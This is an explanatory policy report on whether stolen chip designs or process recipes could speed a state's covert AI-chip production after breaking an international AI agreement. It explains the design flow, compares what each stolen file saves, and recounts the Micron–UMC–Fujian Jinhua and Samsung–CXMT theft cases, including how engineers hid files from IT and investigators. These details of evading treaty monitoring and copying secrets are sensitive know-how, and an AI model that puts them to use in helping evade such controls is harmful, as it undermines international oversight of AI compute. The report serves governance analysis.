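# Stolen and Copied Chip Designs as a Shortcut to Secret AI Chip Production

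## What a chip design is and what breakout means

AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend processors, are chips for training or running artificial intelligence models. Producing one requires a design, which specifies what the chip computes and where every transistor and wire goes, and a manufacturing process, which turns the design into a working chip. Companies hold both as trade secrets, meaning valuable business information that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Employees, rival firms and governments have stolen or copied designs and processes since at least the Cold War.

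In recent years researchers have drafted international agreements that would limit AI chips or what their owners may do with them, but none is in force. A state that cheated on such an agreement or left it would need chips from outside the monitored supply. To make them, it would need a factory, materials and a design. A stolen or copied design could shorten the work, but how much depends on what exactly the thief takes and whether the state has a factory that can use it.

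### Breakout from an agreement on AI chips

Arms control specialists use the word breakout for a rapid attempt to gain a forbidden capability. In the nuclear case, breakout time is how long a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the word for a party's attempt to create superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at every cognitive task, before anyone else can stop it. For chips, breakout has a narrower meaning, which is the attempt to produce AI chips outside an agreement, either secretly or after withdrawing from it. Breakout time then runs from the decision to make the attempt to the first useful output.

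The draft shows roughly what controls such a state would face. It would gather every cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared facilities and put plants that make AI chips under inspection. Any plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Monitoring would start with the fabrication of processors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor) and continue through testing, packaging and assembly. The draft does not list design work among the monitored activities, though it leaves the final list to an annex. As the draft stands, a team of engineers with computers and the usual software could get a chip design ready for fabrication without doing anything that is monitored.

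Scher and colleagues are especially concerned that a state could join, build up an AI chip supply chain while in good standing, and then leave. Chips are useful for a few years, but a factory can keep producing for many more, so the draft controls chipmaking equipment more tightly than chips. Sales of chips between members carry a presumption of approval, while each transfer of chipmaking equipment needs the consensus of the executive council, which weighs the risk that the recipient will divert the machines or withdraw. The council may also cap the yearly output of AI chips so that no state builds up enough spare capacity for a rapid breakout. A state that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice, and the draft provides for the removal of its chipmaking equipment. However, a government that had decided on breakout might not let foreign inspectors remove its lithography machines.

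According to the draft, a country might need much longer, a decade or more, to rebuild the infrastructure if the world dismantled its AI chips and the supply chain behind them. Scher and colleagues chose a more permissive plan that leaves chips and factories in place, and they accept the shorter breakout time that results.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends only four months' notice. This is meant to give members time to stay ahead of an outsider that already has enough chips and starts building a data centre for them, since the fastest construction of that kind so far took around four months. Four months is very little time for a state that still lacks chips. The fastest accelerator project for which a company has published a schedule took nine months just to finish the design. However, a notice period does not stop a state from starting design work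 before it gives notice.

Other proposals would deny advanced chips to some states. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a "Secure Chips Agreement" modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would restrict exports of state-of-the-art chips to states that had not shown compliance with safeguards. A state subject to these restrictions would have an obvious motive to make its own chips.

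The proposals nearly all agree that AI chips would be very hard to produce in secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that covertly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult". It adds that only hundreds to thousands of experts have the skills for frontier AI development, chip design or fabrication, and that other states could check what they are working on. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that hidden factories cannot make frontier AI chips today because of the size and complexity they would need, and that this will probably remain true in the coming years. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that new semiconductor processes have historically taken decades to mature. Much of the argument depends on how few firms there are to watch. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes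 around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print them, and three firms make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

The agreement between these works is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems, since all but one come from the same institute and Koopmanschap and Barten build on that institute's draft. Their argument is also mainly about hiding a new factory, and a state that already runs suitable factories openly does not have to hide one. In *The Lithography Loophole*, an American Enterprise Institute report arguing for tighter export controls, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) think it almost certain that China's several hundred deep ultraviolet machines, an older generation than EUV, can make millions of advanced logic dies (the bare pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) in 2026. Huawei will package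 these dies into accelerators. For a state in that position, the design could well become the slow part of a breakout, at least if it wanted a better chip than its own engineers already have. Koopmanschap and Barten expect factory controls to weaken for everyone else too, as a violation requires less computing and smaller, simpler plants become sufficient.

### From specification to working chip

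The most useful recent schedule is that of Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip. OpenAI designed the architecture, the chip company Broadcom handled the silicon implementation, and the electronics manufacturer Celestica contributed boards and racks. Jalapeño is an inference chip, meaning it runs finished models rather than training new ones.

Work on any accelerator begins with the architecture, which sets how many cores the chip has, how much memory it has, and how data travels between them. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) describes a chip in which a grid of multipliers does the matrix arithmetic. The cores and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are divided into matching slices so that each core has a fast path to the memory nearest to it, and a dedicated network synchronises the slices. Designers record choices like these in specification documents and in a software simulator. OpenAI's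 simulator comes within 5 per cent of the measured hardware.

Engineers then write the RTL, or register-transfer level code, a human-readable description of what the chip's logic does in each clock cycle. For example, `sum <= a + b` means that at the next clock tick the register called "sum" will hold the total of a and b. Outsiders rarely see such code for a commercial processor, so a recent collaboration between OpenAI and the chip designer AMD is informative. OpenAI's models rewrote parts of the RTL of AMD's flagship GPU, and engineering software then confirmed that the circuits still behaved as before. The Chinese technology outlet 快科技 reports in *AI造芯真能成！一年的活5个月干完* (2026) that this improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14 per cent, and that about a year of optimisation took under five months. The models were improving code that AMD's engineers had refined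 for years, which is a different task from writing a GPU's RTL from scratch.

While the RTL is being written, engineers verify it by simulating it on enormous numbers of test cases and proving parts of it mathematically, because a bug that reaches silicon is slow and expensive to fix. On a large chip, verification usually takes more labour than writing the code. The tests are also valuable, because anyone who changes the RTL without them has no good way to tell whether the chip still works.

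A synthesis program then translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of the chip's logic gates and the connections between them. It picks the gates from a library of small ready-made circuits specific to one manufacturing process. In physical design, engineers use software to place the gates and route the wires, producing the layout, a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip. They check that signals arrive on time and that the layout follows the factory's design rules, which set the minimum widths, spacings and overlaps that the process can print reliably. The factory supplies these rules, along with models of its transistors, in a process design kit (PDK).

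For a small processor, software can now do all of this alone. TechSpot's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* describes an AI agent that turned a 219-word specification into a layout file in 12 hours. The processor would barely match the speed of an entry-level Intel chip from 2011, and so far it exists only in simulation. The agent designed it with ASAP7, an academic kit that imitates a 7-nanometre-class process. No commercial factory runs that process, so making the chip would require repeating the physical design with a real factory's kit.

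Tape-out, the handover of the finished layout for mask making, ends the design phase. OpenAI (2026) reports nine months from initial design to tape-out for Jalapeño and believes this is the fastest cycle ever for a high-performance chip of its kind. Shan and colleagues count about sixteen months, from hiring the first team members in mid-2024 to November 2025. The figures differ because they are measured from different starting points. Breakout time is measured from a state's decision, when it may still have to assemble a team, so sixteen months is the better guide.

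Both are short by the industry's standards. A custom chip typically takes 18 to 24 months to design from scratch, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*, and Futurum's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* likewise describes a multi-year cycle for custom AI silicon. *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), also gives 18 to 24 months as the usual cycle and reports that AI is now pushing it below a year. Its main example is again Jalapeño, so there is less independent evidence for the shorter figure than the number of reports suggests.

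Jalapeño also had advantages that a state in breakout might lack. OpenAI says its own models shortened the design, measurement and verification loops. Tom's Hardware also points to Broadcom's extensive reuse of logic across customers' chips. Such ready-made parts, which include memory interfaces and network links, are called IP blocks. 虎嗅网 counts them among the hardest things in the industry to replicate, along with the records of real designs that never leave the companies that made them.

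OpenAI's announcements do not divide the nine months among RTL, verification and physical design, which overlap heavily. The cost of the design phase, largely salaries, software and licences, is even less clear. Shan and colleagues report only that OpenAI spent a great deal. For scale, 虎嗅网 puts the labour cost of chip design across the whole industry at more than $80 billion a year.

Costs become more definite after tape-out. A set of masks, the plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip, often costs tens of millions of dollars for an advanced process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out*. The factory uses the masks to build up the chips layer by layer on silicon wafers, following its process recipe, which lists the manufacturing steps in order and the machine settings for each. Testing then identifies the dies that work, and the share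 that do is called the yield. Packaging joins the working dies to their HBM. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC also dominates packaging for frontier accelerators, with no rival of comparable scale or yield.

Jalapeño seems to have taken about six months to go through masks, wafers and packaging. According to Shan and colleagues, the design taped out in November 2025, and by late August 2026 work on actual silicon had been under way for only three months. By then, a revised version with roughly 25 per cent better performance per watt was already in the factory. Tom's Hardware estimates that a revision to fix a mistake adds months of delay and tens of millions of dollars.

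Nine months after tape-out, Jalapeño was still not in service. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) lists production qualification and software among the unfinished work and gives the end of 2026 as the planned date of first deployment. Shan and colleagues don't expect most of the volume until the end of 2027. Nvidia, which has far more experience, completed the corresponding tape-out of its Rubin accelerator in October 2025 and was beginning to ship systems in August 2026. Jalapeño's schedule therefore runs about two and a half years from first hire to first deployment, with design taking a little over half of that time.

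### What a thief could take

Each stage leaves files behind, and the files differ greatly in what they are worth to somebody else.

| Item | What its holder can skip | What remains to do |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture documents and simulator | Much of the trial and error over what to build | RTL and everything after it |
| RTL with its tests | Architecture, coding and most of the verification of the logic | Synthesis, physical design, and the blocks that RTL does not describe |
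| Netlist | Synthesis as well, if the same gate library is available | Physical design |
| Layout | Nearly the whole design phase, if a factory with the matching process will make the chip | Masks, manufacture, packaging, testing |
| PDK | Guesswork about what a given factory can print | The chip design itself, and access to that factory |
| Process recipe | Part of a factory's experiments on the way to a good yield | Machines, tuning, and a chip design |
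| Compiler and drivers | Much of the software work once chips exist | The chip |

The netlist is less useful than its late place in the sequence suggests. Like a compiled computer program, it is complete but lacks the names, comments and structure that let an engineer understand it, so it is hard to repair or adapt. Reverse engineers try to recover the netlist from a finished chip.

A breakout also needs software, because a chip that no one can program is useless. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* identifies the immature software stack as that chip's weak point. OpenAI's engineers write its kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic, almost at the level of machine instructions, and some run to about 3,000 lines. AI has begun to reduce this work. OpenAI used it to bring three models from outside the original production plan to high performance within two months, which lowers the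 value of stolen compilers to anyone with good coding models. An exact copy of a chip already on the market could, in principle, run the software that the original's maker provides to customers.

### Why a layout fits one process and RTL fits many

The line of RTL quoted above describes an addition. It contains no physical widths, voltages or materials, so a synthesis program can build the adder from any factory's gates if it has that factory's library. A layout consists only of shapes, whose sizes come from one factory's design rules.

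Suppose a thief obtains the layout of a chip designed for TSMC's 3-nanometre process and takes it to a factory with a coarser process. Many of the lines are too thin and too close together for the machines there to print. Enlarging the whole layout does not solve this, because design rules do not all scale by the same factor. The coarser process may have a minimum wire width 1.5 times as large but a minimum gap between contacts twice as large, or it may have fewer metal layers for routing the wires. Even if the layout met the rules, the transistors would have different speeds and leakage, so some signals might arrive too late. Another company's 3-nanometre process would hardly be better, since the number is a trade name and the rules behind it differ from company to company. In practice the thief has to go back to the netlist or the RTL and repeat the physical design.

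RTL is easier to move to another manufacturing process, but the move can require redesign or reduce the chip's speed. Jalapeño's compute die already fills a reticle, the largest area that a lithography machine can expose in one shot. On a coarser process the same logic would not fit in a single exposure, so the new owner would have to remove cores or split the chip in two, which means changing the RTL and verifying it again. Designers also divide the work between clock cycles for a certain transistor speed, so slower transistors force a slower clock or a rewrite. Some parts of an accelerator have no useful RTL. The circuits that send data to the HBM or to other chips at very high speed are partly analogue, and specialists draw and tune them for one process at a time. A state with stolen RTL would have to find substitutes or design its own.

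A factory that had reproduced TSMC's process closely enough to use the same design rules could, in principle, avoid this problem and print layouts drawn for TSMC. A stolen layout is therefore worth most to a state that has also stolen or otherwise matched the process.

### Design secrets and process secrets

Design secrets (architecture, RTL, netlist, layout) shorten the design phase. Process secrets, above all the recipe, shorten the long run of experiments in which the factory's engineers adjust temperatures, gas flows, exposure times and cleaning steps until enough of the dies on each wafer work. The PDK falls between the two because it reveals a good deal about the process, but the factory writes it so that outsiders can design chips.

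Design knowledge and manufacturing knowledge cannot replace each other. A factory could not learn how to etch a transistor from a complete set of Nvidia's RTL, and TSMC's process recipe contains nothing about how to multiply matrices. An accelerator design falls behind within a few years as better chips appear, while knowledge of how to run a process carries over in part to the next process and to every product the factory makes.

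News reports tend to call both chip designs and manufacturing processes "stolen chip technology", which makes it harder to see what the court record shows about breakout. Most prosecuted cases concern process secrets, such as how Micron and Samsung make memory chips or how TSMC makes its most advanced logic chips. Fewer cases concern processor designs, including files from Google.

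## Micron, UMC and Fujian Jinhua

The best documented case about process secrets concerns dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the working memory of computers and phones. DRAM stores each bit as a charge in its own capacitor. The HBM in AI accelerators consists of stacked DRAM dies, so a state in breakout would need somebody who can manufacture DRAM. Micron, of Boise, Idaho, is the only American company that does. In 2016 the Taiwanese contract manufacturer United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC) agreed to develop a DRAM process for Fujian Jinhua, a new Chinese state company. Engineers who moved from Micron to UMC brought Micron's files with them. UMC pleaded guilty in the United States to one count of trade-secret theft, and an American judge acquitted Jinhua.

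### The agreement and the engineers

China could not make advanced DRAM in 2015. The Chinese company Tsinghua Unigroup tried to buy the capability that year by offering $23 billion for Micron, but Micron declined because it expected American regulators to block the sale, according to Huang's *Micron versus UMC and Fujian Jinhua*.

Jinhua took a less direct route, through an agreement with UMC. The US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. United Microelectronics Corporation, et al* (2018), dates the agreement to January 2016. UMC would do the research and development, Jinhua would build the factory and mass-produce the chips, and the two would own the technology jointly. Jinhua would provide $300 million for development equipment and pay UMC another $400 million as the work progressed. Chinese government bodies put $5.65 billion into Jinhua, which was founded only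 in February. The agreement itself was legal, and Taiwan's economics ministry approved it in April. UMC (2020) dates the final contract to May.

UMC was a slightly odd partner for Jinhua, as Huang points out, because its main business was logic chips. But in September 2015 it hired Chen Zhengkun, also known as Stephen Chen, as a senior vice president. Until that July, Chen had been president of Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary and had run the factory that made its 25-nanometre DRAM. At UMC, he helped negotiate with Jinhua and took charge of the new division that would develop the memory.

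Chen then recruited several of his former staff. One was He Jianting (J.T. Ho), a manager in process integration, which means fitting hundreds of manufacturing steps together so that later steps do not ruin earlier ones. Integration engineers see much more of the process than specialists in etching or cleaning do. Ho took Micron files with him when he left in October 2015. Another recruit, Wang Yungming (Kenny Wang), stayed at Micron until April 2016, and prosecutors allege that during some of those months he sent Ho confidential information through a messaging app and private email.

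In his last weeks at Micron, Wang copied more than 900 files to USB drives and his Google account. He ran a deletion program on his laptop, told Micron he was leaving for the family business, and started work at UMC two days later. According to Huang, UMC had offered to match his Micron salary and add a bonus if he also signed a contract with Jinhua and went to work in mainland China. Wang later told investigators that he only cared about "the output, making money, and then retiring".

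UMC's IT department found Micron's material on Ho's work computer. Chen then approved two laptops outside the company network so that employees could keep reading the files without IT detecting it. UMC admitted this as part of its plea, according to the US Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft in Criminal Case*. UMC maintains that its top management, which evidently does not include Chen, knew nothing of what the engineers were doing.

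### The eight trade secrets

Prosecutors listed eight trade secrets. The first was all the stolen information taken together as a compilation, and the other seven were individual documents from the files.

| Trade secret | What it contained | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Everything taken, considered together | Micron's way of combining public and secret elements into a DRAM process | Mostly recipe, with some design rules |
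| 2. "Traveler" for 25 nm DRAM, 233 pages | The manufacturing process from beginning to end, with specifications | Process recipe |
| 3. Implant conditions, spreadsheet | Settings for making each type of transistor in the 25 nm chip | Process recipe |
| 4. Implant conditions for the tracking software, spreadsheet | Data for following 25 nm wafers through the factory and checking the result of each step | Process recipe |
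| 5. Design rules for 25 nm DRAM, spreadsheet | How to layer the chip and how far apart its elements must be | Design rules |
| 6. Traveler for 20 nm DRAM, 302 pages | The same for the next generation, and what changed from 25 nm | Process recipe |
| 7. Traveler for 1x nm DRAM, 360 pages | The same for Micron's most advanced memory at the time | Process recipe |
| 8. Summary of the 1x nm process, 260 pages | A comparison with earlier generations and the reasons for each change | Process recipe |

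A traveler is the document that goes through the factory with a batch of wafers and lists what to do to them. Implantation shoots charged atoms into the silicon to control how the transistors conduct. The first three recipe documents fit together. The traveler gives the order of the steps, the implant table gives settings under process codes that match the traveler's, and the third file feeds such data to the software that monitors production. The summary of the 1x process may have been the most useful to an experienced engineer, because a recipe is written for one factory's machines and anyone adapting it to others will want to know why each step is there.

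So six of the seven documents are recipes and one contains design rules. None is a chip design in the sense of RTL, a netlist or a layout. The public discussion obscured this distinction. Prosecutors wrote repeatedly of Micron's DRAM "design", and President Trump told the United Nations in 2019 that a Chinese state company had allegedly stolen "Micron's designs, valued at up to $8.7 billion", according to the Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage* (2024). The confusion is understandable for memory, because a DRAM chip is largely one small cell repeated billions of times, and the shape of that cell depends heavily on the process that makes it. Design knowledge and process knowledge are easier to separate for an AI accelerator.

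### How Micron's rules got into UMC's

Prosecutors traced only one of the eight, the spreadsheet of design rules, from Micron's servers into a specific UMC document on a specific date.

Every number in a set of design rules is a compromise. If wires are too close together, some will touch or disturb each other's signals, but wider spacing makes the chip larger, so fewer fit on a wafer. A factory finds the right distance by printing test patterns with many different spacings and measuring which ones fail. A company new to a process starts with estimates and corrects them over several rounds of test wafers. UMC's own rules were at version 0.1, while Micron's spreadsheet was marked as revision 13 and so presumably contained the results of many such rounds.

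According to the indictment, Wang downloaded the spreadsheet from Micron's servers on 28 February 2016, uploaded it to his Google account in early May, and emailed it to himself at UMC on 22 May. In July or August, at another UMC employee's direction, he opened it on his UMC laptop and supplied figures for the 32-nanometre DRAM UMC was developing. Other employees had instructions to use his figures to complete UMC's layout rules. The resulting document, "UMC 32nm DRAM Process Topological Layout Rule", has an approval date of 1 August 2016. Both files were in Wang's Google Drive, and prosecutors say a comparison shows that UMC's rules contain Micron's information.

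In the facts that accompanied its plea, UMC admitted that Wang used one file containing Micron's trade secrets to adjust UMC's rules. In its own statement, the company said that an employee entered parameters from the trade secret into an early draft, against company policy, and that it later made significant efforts to remove unauthorised information from the process. Neither account includes the number of rules changed or the size of the changes.

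The numbers for a 25-nanometre process cannot have been exactly right for a 32-nanometre one, even scaled up. The spreadsheet was probably more useful as a check on UMC's estimates. It would have shown which distances Micron had found critical and how much margin it had allowed, and an engineer who knows this can run fewer test wafers. This kind of help is also hard to undo, because even after a company replaces a copied figure with one from its own measurements, its engineers will still know roughly where to look.

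Two years before its plea, UMC responded to the wider accusation of copying by arguing that its memory cell had a "3x2 layout" and was completely different from Micron's 2x3 cell (UMC, 2018). These figures are presumably the lengths of the cell's sides in multiples of the smallest feature size, so the two cells would have the same area but different proportions. This is a serious argument against wholesale copying, because if the cells differ, so do the positions of the capacitors and the lines that connect them, and much of Micron's recipe for the memory array would not have worked unchanged.

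The argument is a much weaker defense of UMC when applied to the spreadsheet, whose file name contains the words "Design rules Periphery". The periphery of a DRAM chip is the circuitry around the memory cells that selects, reads and refreshes them. Two companies can have quite different cells and still use similar spacings in the periphery.

UMC also objected to the claim that it knew nothing about DRAM. It said it had manufactured DRAM from 1996 to 2010, at one point with an internal team of well over 150 people. It also said that close to 300 people had at times worked on the new project, fewer than a tenth of them from Micron. The American summary of the plea describes UMC as a company that had made logic chips and "did not make DRAM memory chips". The two descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because by UMC's own dates it had stopped making DRAM more than five years before the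 project began.

UMC's last point was that Micron had itself bought the 25-nanometre technology, along with the Taiwanese company Rexchip and the Japanese company Elpida, rather than inventing it. This doesn't change who owned the secrets in 2016, but it matters for judging how much the files contributed. Chen had been Rexchip's general manager and chairman before Micron acquired it, so he would have known a great deal about the process without the files.

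### Two countries' courts

Taiwanese investigators searched UMC's offices and the homes of Ho and Wang in February 2017. UMC admitted that during the search, Ho and Wang asked a colleague to hide papers, notes, USB drives, a phone and a laptop. According to the indictment, though, a UMC employee told Ho and Wang to get rid of the devices. The investigators recovered one of the two off-network laptops. Somebody had reformatted the hard drive of the other and concealed it. That month, Chen became president of Jinhua, in charge of its factory.

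Micron sued UMC and Jinhua in California that December. It was not obvious that an American court could hear the case, since it concerned what Taiwanese engineers had done in Taiwan for a Chinese company. Jones Day (2019), the firm that represented Micron, reports that the court accepted jurisdiction in May 2019. The defendants had recruited staff and met suppliers in California, and the secrets had come from servers in the United States.

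The first judgment came in Taiwan, where the Taichung District Court convicted UMC, Ho, Wang and a third employee, Rong Le-tien, in June 2020. It fined the company NT$100 million, or $3.36 million at the exchange rate in the Taipei Times (2020), and sentenced the three men to between 4.5 and 6.5 years in prison. Unlike the American case, the Taiwanese case included Rong as a defendant but not Chen.

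According to UMC, the 182-page judgment found that one former Micron employee had disclosed parts of one trade secret to some colleagues. The court refused the prosecutor's request to take $700 million from UMC, because it saw no evidence that UMC had used the secret or given it to Jinhua. Four months later UMC admitted in San Francisco that the same secret had gone into a draft of its design rules. The finding and the admission are consistent if the Taiwanese judges meant use in the finished process, but this account of their findings comes from UMC.

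In October 2020, UMC pleaded guilty in the United States to one count involving one trade secret, a much narrower case than the indictment. It paid a $60 million fine, the second largest ever in a criminal trade-secret case, accepted three years' probation and agreed to help prosecute Jinhua. In return, prosecutors dropped the charges of economic espionage and conspiracy against UMC. They also dropped the allegation that UMC and Jinhua had put Micron's secrets into five patents and a patent application, all naming Ho as an inventor. UMC's lawyers said in an interview, *The Latham Team That Whittled DOJ's 'China Initiative' Case Against UMC Down* (Todd, 2020), that the judge had left any compensation for Micron to the civil suit. UMC settled that suit in November 2021 for an undisclosed sum, according to Law360's *United States of America v. United Microelectronics Corporation et al*.

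In January 2022, Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court acquitted Rong and reduced Ho's sentence to one year and Wang's to six months. It also cut UMC's fine to NT$20 million (about $720,000), which the company would not have to pay if it stayed within the law for two years (Taipei Times, 2022).

Prosecutors appealed in the case of the individuals, and in August 2022 Taiwan's Supreme Court sent that case back to the lower court. The dispute was over whether the men had intended the secrets for use outside Taiwan, which carries one to ten years in prison instead of a maximum of five. The Supreme Court wanted the lower court to consider evidence that included Ho's employment contract with Jinhua, a plan to pay bonuses into bank accounts in mainland China, and a message in which Wang described doing the research in Taiwan and transferring the technology to the mainland.

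Rong's case was still open in November 2024. That month, the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court's *智慧財產及商業法院刑事裁定 113年度刑智聲字第33號* (2024) allowed him and his lawyers to read certain evidence about UMC's own DRAM design rules only on the court's premises and forbade them to copy it. UMC had asked for the restriction, and the court agreed that a competitor who obtained the material could erode UMC's advantage. The court thus still treated the rules as valuable in 2024, although UMC had called the memory a few generations old in 2018.

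Jinhua's trial in San Francisco began in early 2022, before Judge Maxine Chesney and without a jury. The prosecution's difficulty was connecting Jinhua with what had happened at UMC. Bloomberg News' *Blacklisted Chinese Chipmaker Seeks Vindication in US Trial* quotes Chesney at a pretrial hearing: "You want to say Mr. Chen is Jinhua." She called Chen pivotal, because the prosecution needed his state of mind to establish Jinhua's. But Chen was a UMC executive when Ho and Wang took the files and when Wang used the spreadsheet, and he did not take over at Jinhua until the month of the searches. No one expected him to appear, since the United States has no extradition treaty with Taiwan or China. Jinhua argued that none of the six million documents in the case recorded an agreement with UMC to steal anything.

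Law360's *USA v. United Microelectronics Corporation et al* covers some of the later evidence. In August 2023 Jinhua's chair testified by video from China that the company "would never" use stolen trade secrets. Under cross-examination, the chair could not explain how an outside auditor had confirmed that Jinhua's memory technology contained none. In closing arguments that September, prosecutors argued that three Jinhua executives had conspired to steal Micron's technology. Micron and Jinhua settled in December, and both companies dropped all claims against each other.

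Chesney acquitted Jinhua on 27 February 2024 of two conspiracy charges and one of economic espionage. She announced her decision orally, and the one-page written order gives no reasons. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges*, she concluded that the prosecutors had failed to prove that Jinhua misappropriated Micron's data. She may have doubted that the data ever reached Jinhua, or only that Jinhua knew where it came from. Her remarks before the trial weakly suggest the second. Either way, the acquittal is consistent with UMC's plea, because UMC admitted what happened inside UMC and denies passing on any of Micron's secrets. The claim that a Chinese factory obtained Micron's recipe remains an allegation.

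### What the files gained

The value most often cited in this case, "at least $400 million and up to $8.75 billion", comes from the prosecutors. It is meant to represent what the secrets were worth to UMC and Jinhua, including the research costs they avoided. The indictment gives no calculation for it and applies the same range to all eight secrets together and to each one separately. Both uses can be correct only if seven of the secrets added no value. The lower figure equals the fee that Jinhua had promised UMC.

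The valuation also mattered legally, because the maximum fine is three times the value of the secret. On that basis, the US Department of Justice's *PRC State-Owned Company, Taiwan Company, and Three Individuals Charged With Economic Espionage* (2018) put each company's maximum fine at more than $20 billion. UMC paid less than a sixth of the lower valuation, but its fine was negotiated and covered only one secret, so it doesn't measure the secrets' value either.

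UMC said in November 2018 that it had spent "hundreds of millions of New Taiwan Dollars" on the project, or somewhere between $6 million and $33 million. A prosecutor could argue that so small a sum is a sign that UMC relied mostly on Micron's files. UMC could equally argue that an old process is cheap to develop, so nobody would need to steal $400 million worth of help.

UMC says it transferred the first-generation process to Jinhua in September 2018, 32 months after the January 2016 agreement. Jinhua was still some months away from full production at that point. According to the indictment, Chen announced at a recruiting fair in California in October 2016 that the transfer had already taken place, but he was trying to attract engineers, and the design rules had been at version 0.1 less than three months earlier.

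The project took nearly three years to get close to mass production of a type of memory that other companies had been mass-producing since 2012. UMC had the former head of a Micron factory and some of his engineers, was using at least one of Micron's documents, and could buy American machines. The work might have taken four or five years without the files, but there is no comparable project without stolen files to check this against. It is equally possible that the people Chen hired mattered far more than anything on their USB drives. The case does show that files of this kind don't shorten process development to months, at least for a company in UMC's position.

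UMC had to hide the files from its own IT department, and after the searches it spent effort removing the Micron information it had used. A state in breakout would already have decided to break an agreement, so it could give all 900 files to its engineers and tell them to use whatever helped. It would probably gain more than UMC did, but it would also have to manage without American machines, a problem Jinhua faced too.

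### Jinhua without its suppliers

The day after the 2016 recruiting fair, Chen and officials from China toured three equipment makers in California. These were Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA-Tencor, which supply machines that deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip. The US Commerce Department put Jinhua on its Entity List at the end of October 2018, a few days before the indictment became public and more than five years before the acquittal. The listing barred American suppliers from selling to Jinhua.

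Bloomberg reports that Jinhua's $6 billion plant was within months of full-scale production when the ban suddenly stopped it from buying chipmaking equipment, and that many American and European suppliers and engineers left Jinjiang, the city where the plant stands. The ban nearly bankrupted Jinhua and stopped construction, according to Caixin Global's *Taiwan's UMC Pleads Guilty in US Trade Secret Theft Case* (2020), and UMC suspended its part of the research. Within a few months, Huang writes, Jinhua had stopped making memory chips.

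If UMC's date for the transfer is correct, Jinhua had received a complete DRAM process about a month before the ban. It also had the building, much of the equipment and state funding, but it still could not continue. A factory in trial production has only some of the machines it will need for volume production, and it depends on their makers for spare parts and for the engineers who install and tune them. Replacing one company's etching machine with another's also means finding new settings for every step that uses it, which makes parts of the existing process obsolete.

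Jinhua resumed operations only in 2022, with help from Huawei, and made logic chips instead of memory. The acquittal could not by itself restore its old suppliers, because the Commerce Department decides who is on the Entity List and does not need a conviction. Huang's account of the company's output ends with the restart, so it is uncertain whether Jinhua has since gone back to memory.

A state planning a breakout would take the obvious precaution of buying the machines and a stock of spare parts while still in good standing, and Scher and colleagues worry about this manoeuvre. The restart also shows the limits of cutting off supplies. Jinhua lost more than three years and its original product because of the ban, but the factory survived, and a Chinese company that was itself under American sanctions got it running again.

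## Samsung's memory processes at CXMT and Chengdu Gaozhen

Jinhua lost its suppliers before anyone could see how much Micron's files would help a working factory. Two other Chinese companies got further, using processes that South Korean prosecutors say came from Samsung. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), in Hefei, has become the world's fourth-largest maker of DRAM. Chengdu Gaozhen, a much smaller company founded by a former Samsung executive, produced pilot wafers in 2022. The Korean authorities have published figures for what Samsung spent on these processes and how quickly the two companies reproduced them. These figures are the closest thing to a measurement of what a stolen process is worth, but they come from the police and prosecutors building the cases, and both companies also had a good deal of other help.

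### Six hundred steps in a notebook

Samsung completed the world's first 18-nanometre DRAM process in 2016. *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China* (Diep Anh, 2025) reports that, according to prosecutors, the work took five years and cost 1.6 trillion won (about $1.08 billion). Also in 2016, the entrepreneur Zhu Yiming and Hefei's city government founded CXMT. Zhu's previous company designed other kinds of memory and owned no factory, so the founders had neither a DRAM cell nor a process for making one, according to *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026).

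Two former Samsung employees, Kim and Jeon, were the first Koreans to join CXMT. Kim, a department head, took charge of development. Jeon had spent 28 years at Samsung, where he estimated the cost of factory equipment, and he did similar work in Hefei. In August 2016, immediately after joining, Jeon and a colleague who was evidently Kim presented CXMT's executives with an investment plan for an 18-nanometre line. According to TechSpot, Jeon testified ten years later that the company lacked basic laboratory facilities and had never planned to do its own research. He said the executives wanted Samsung's recipe from the start.

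This document, which Samsung calls the Process Recipe Plan, lists about 600 steps, with the machine and conditions for each. Prosecutors say that a Samsung engineer named Park copied the steps by hand into a company notebook because Samsung would probably have noticed copied files or photographs. They say Park then gave the notebook to Kim. They identified Park from the handwriting. Park has lived in China for nearly ten years and is the subject of an Interpol red notice.

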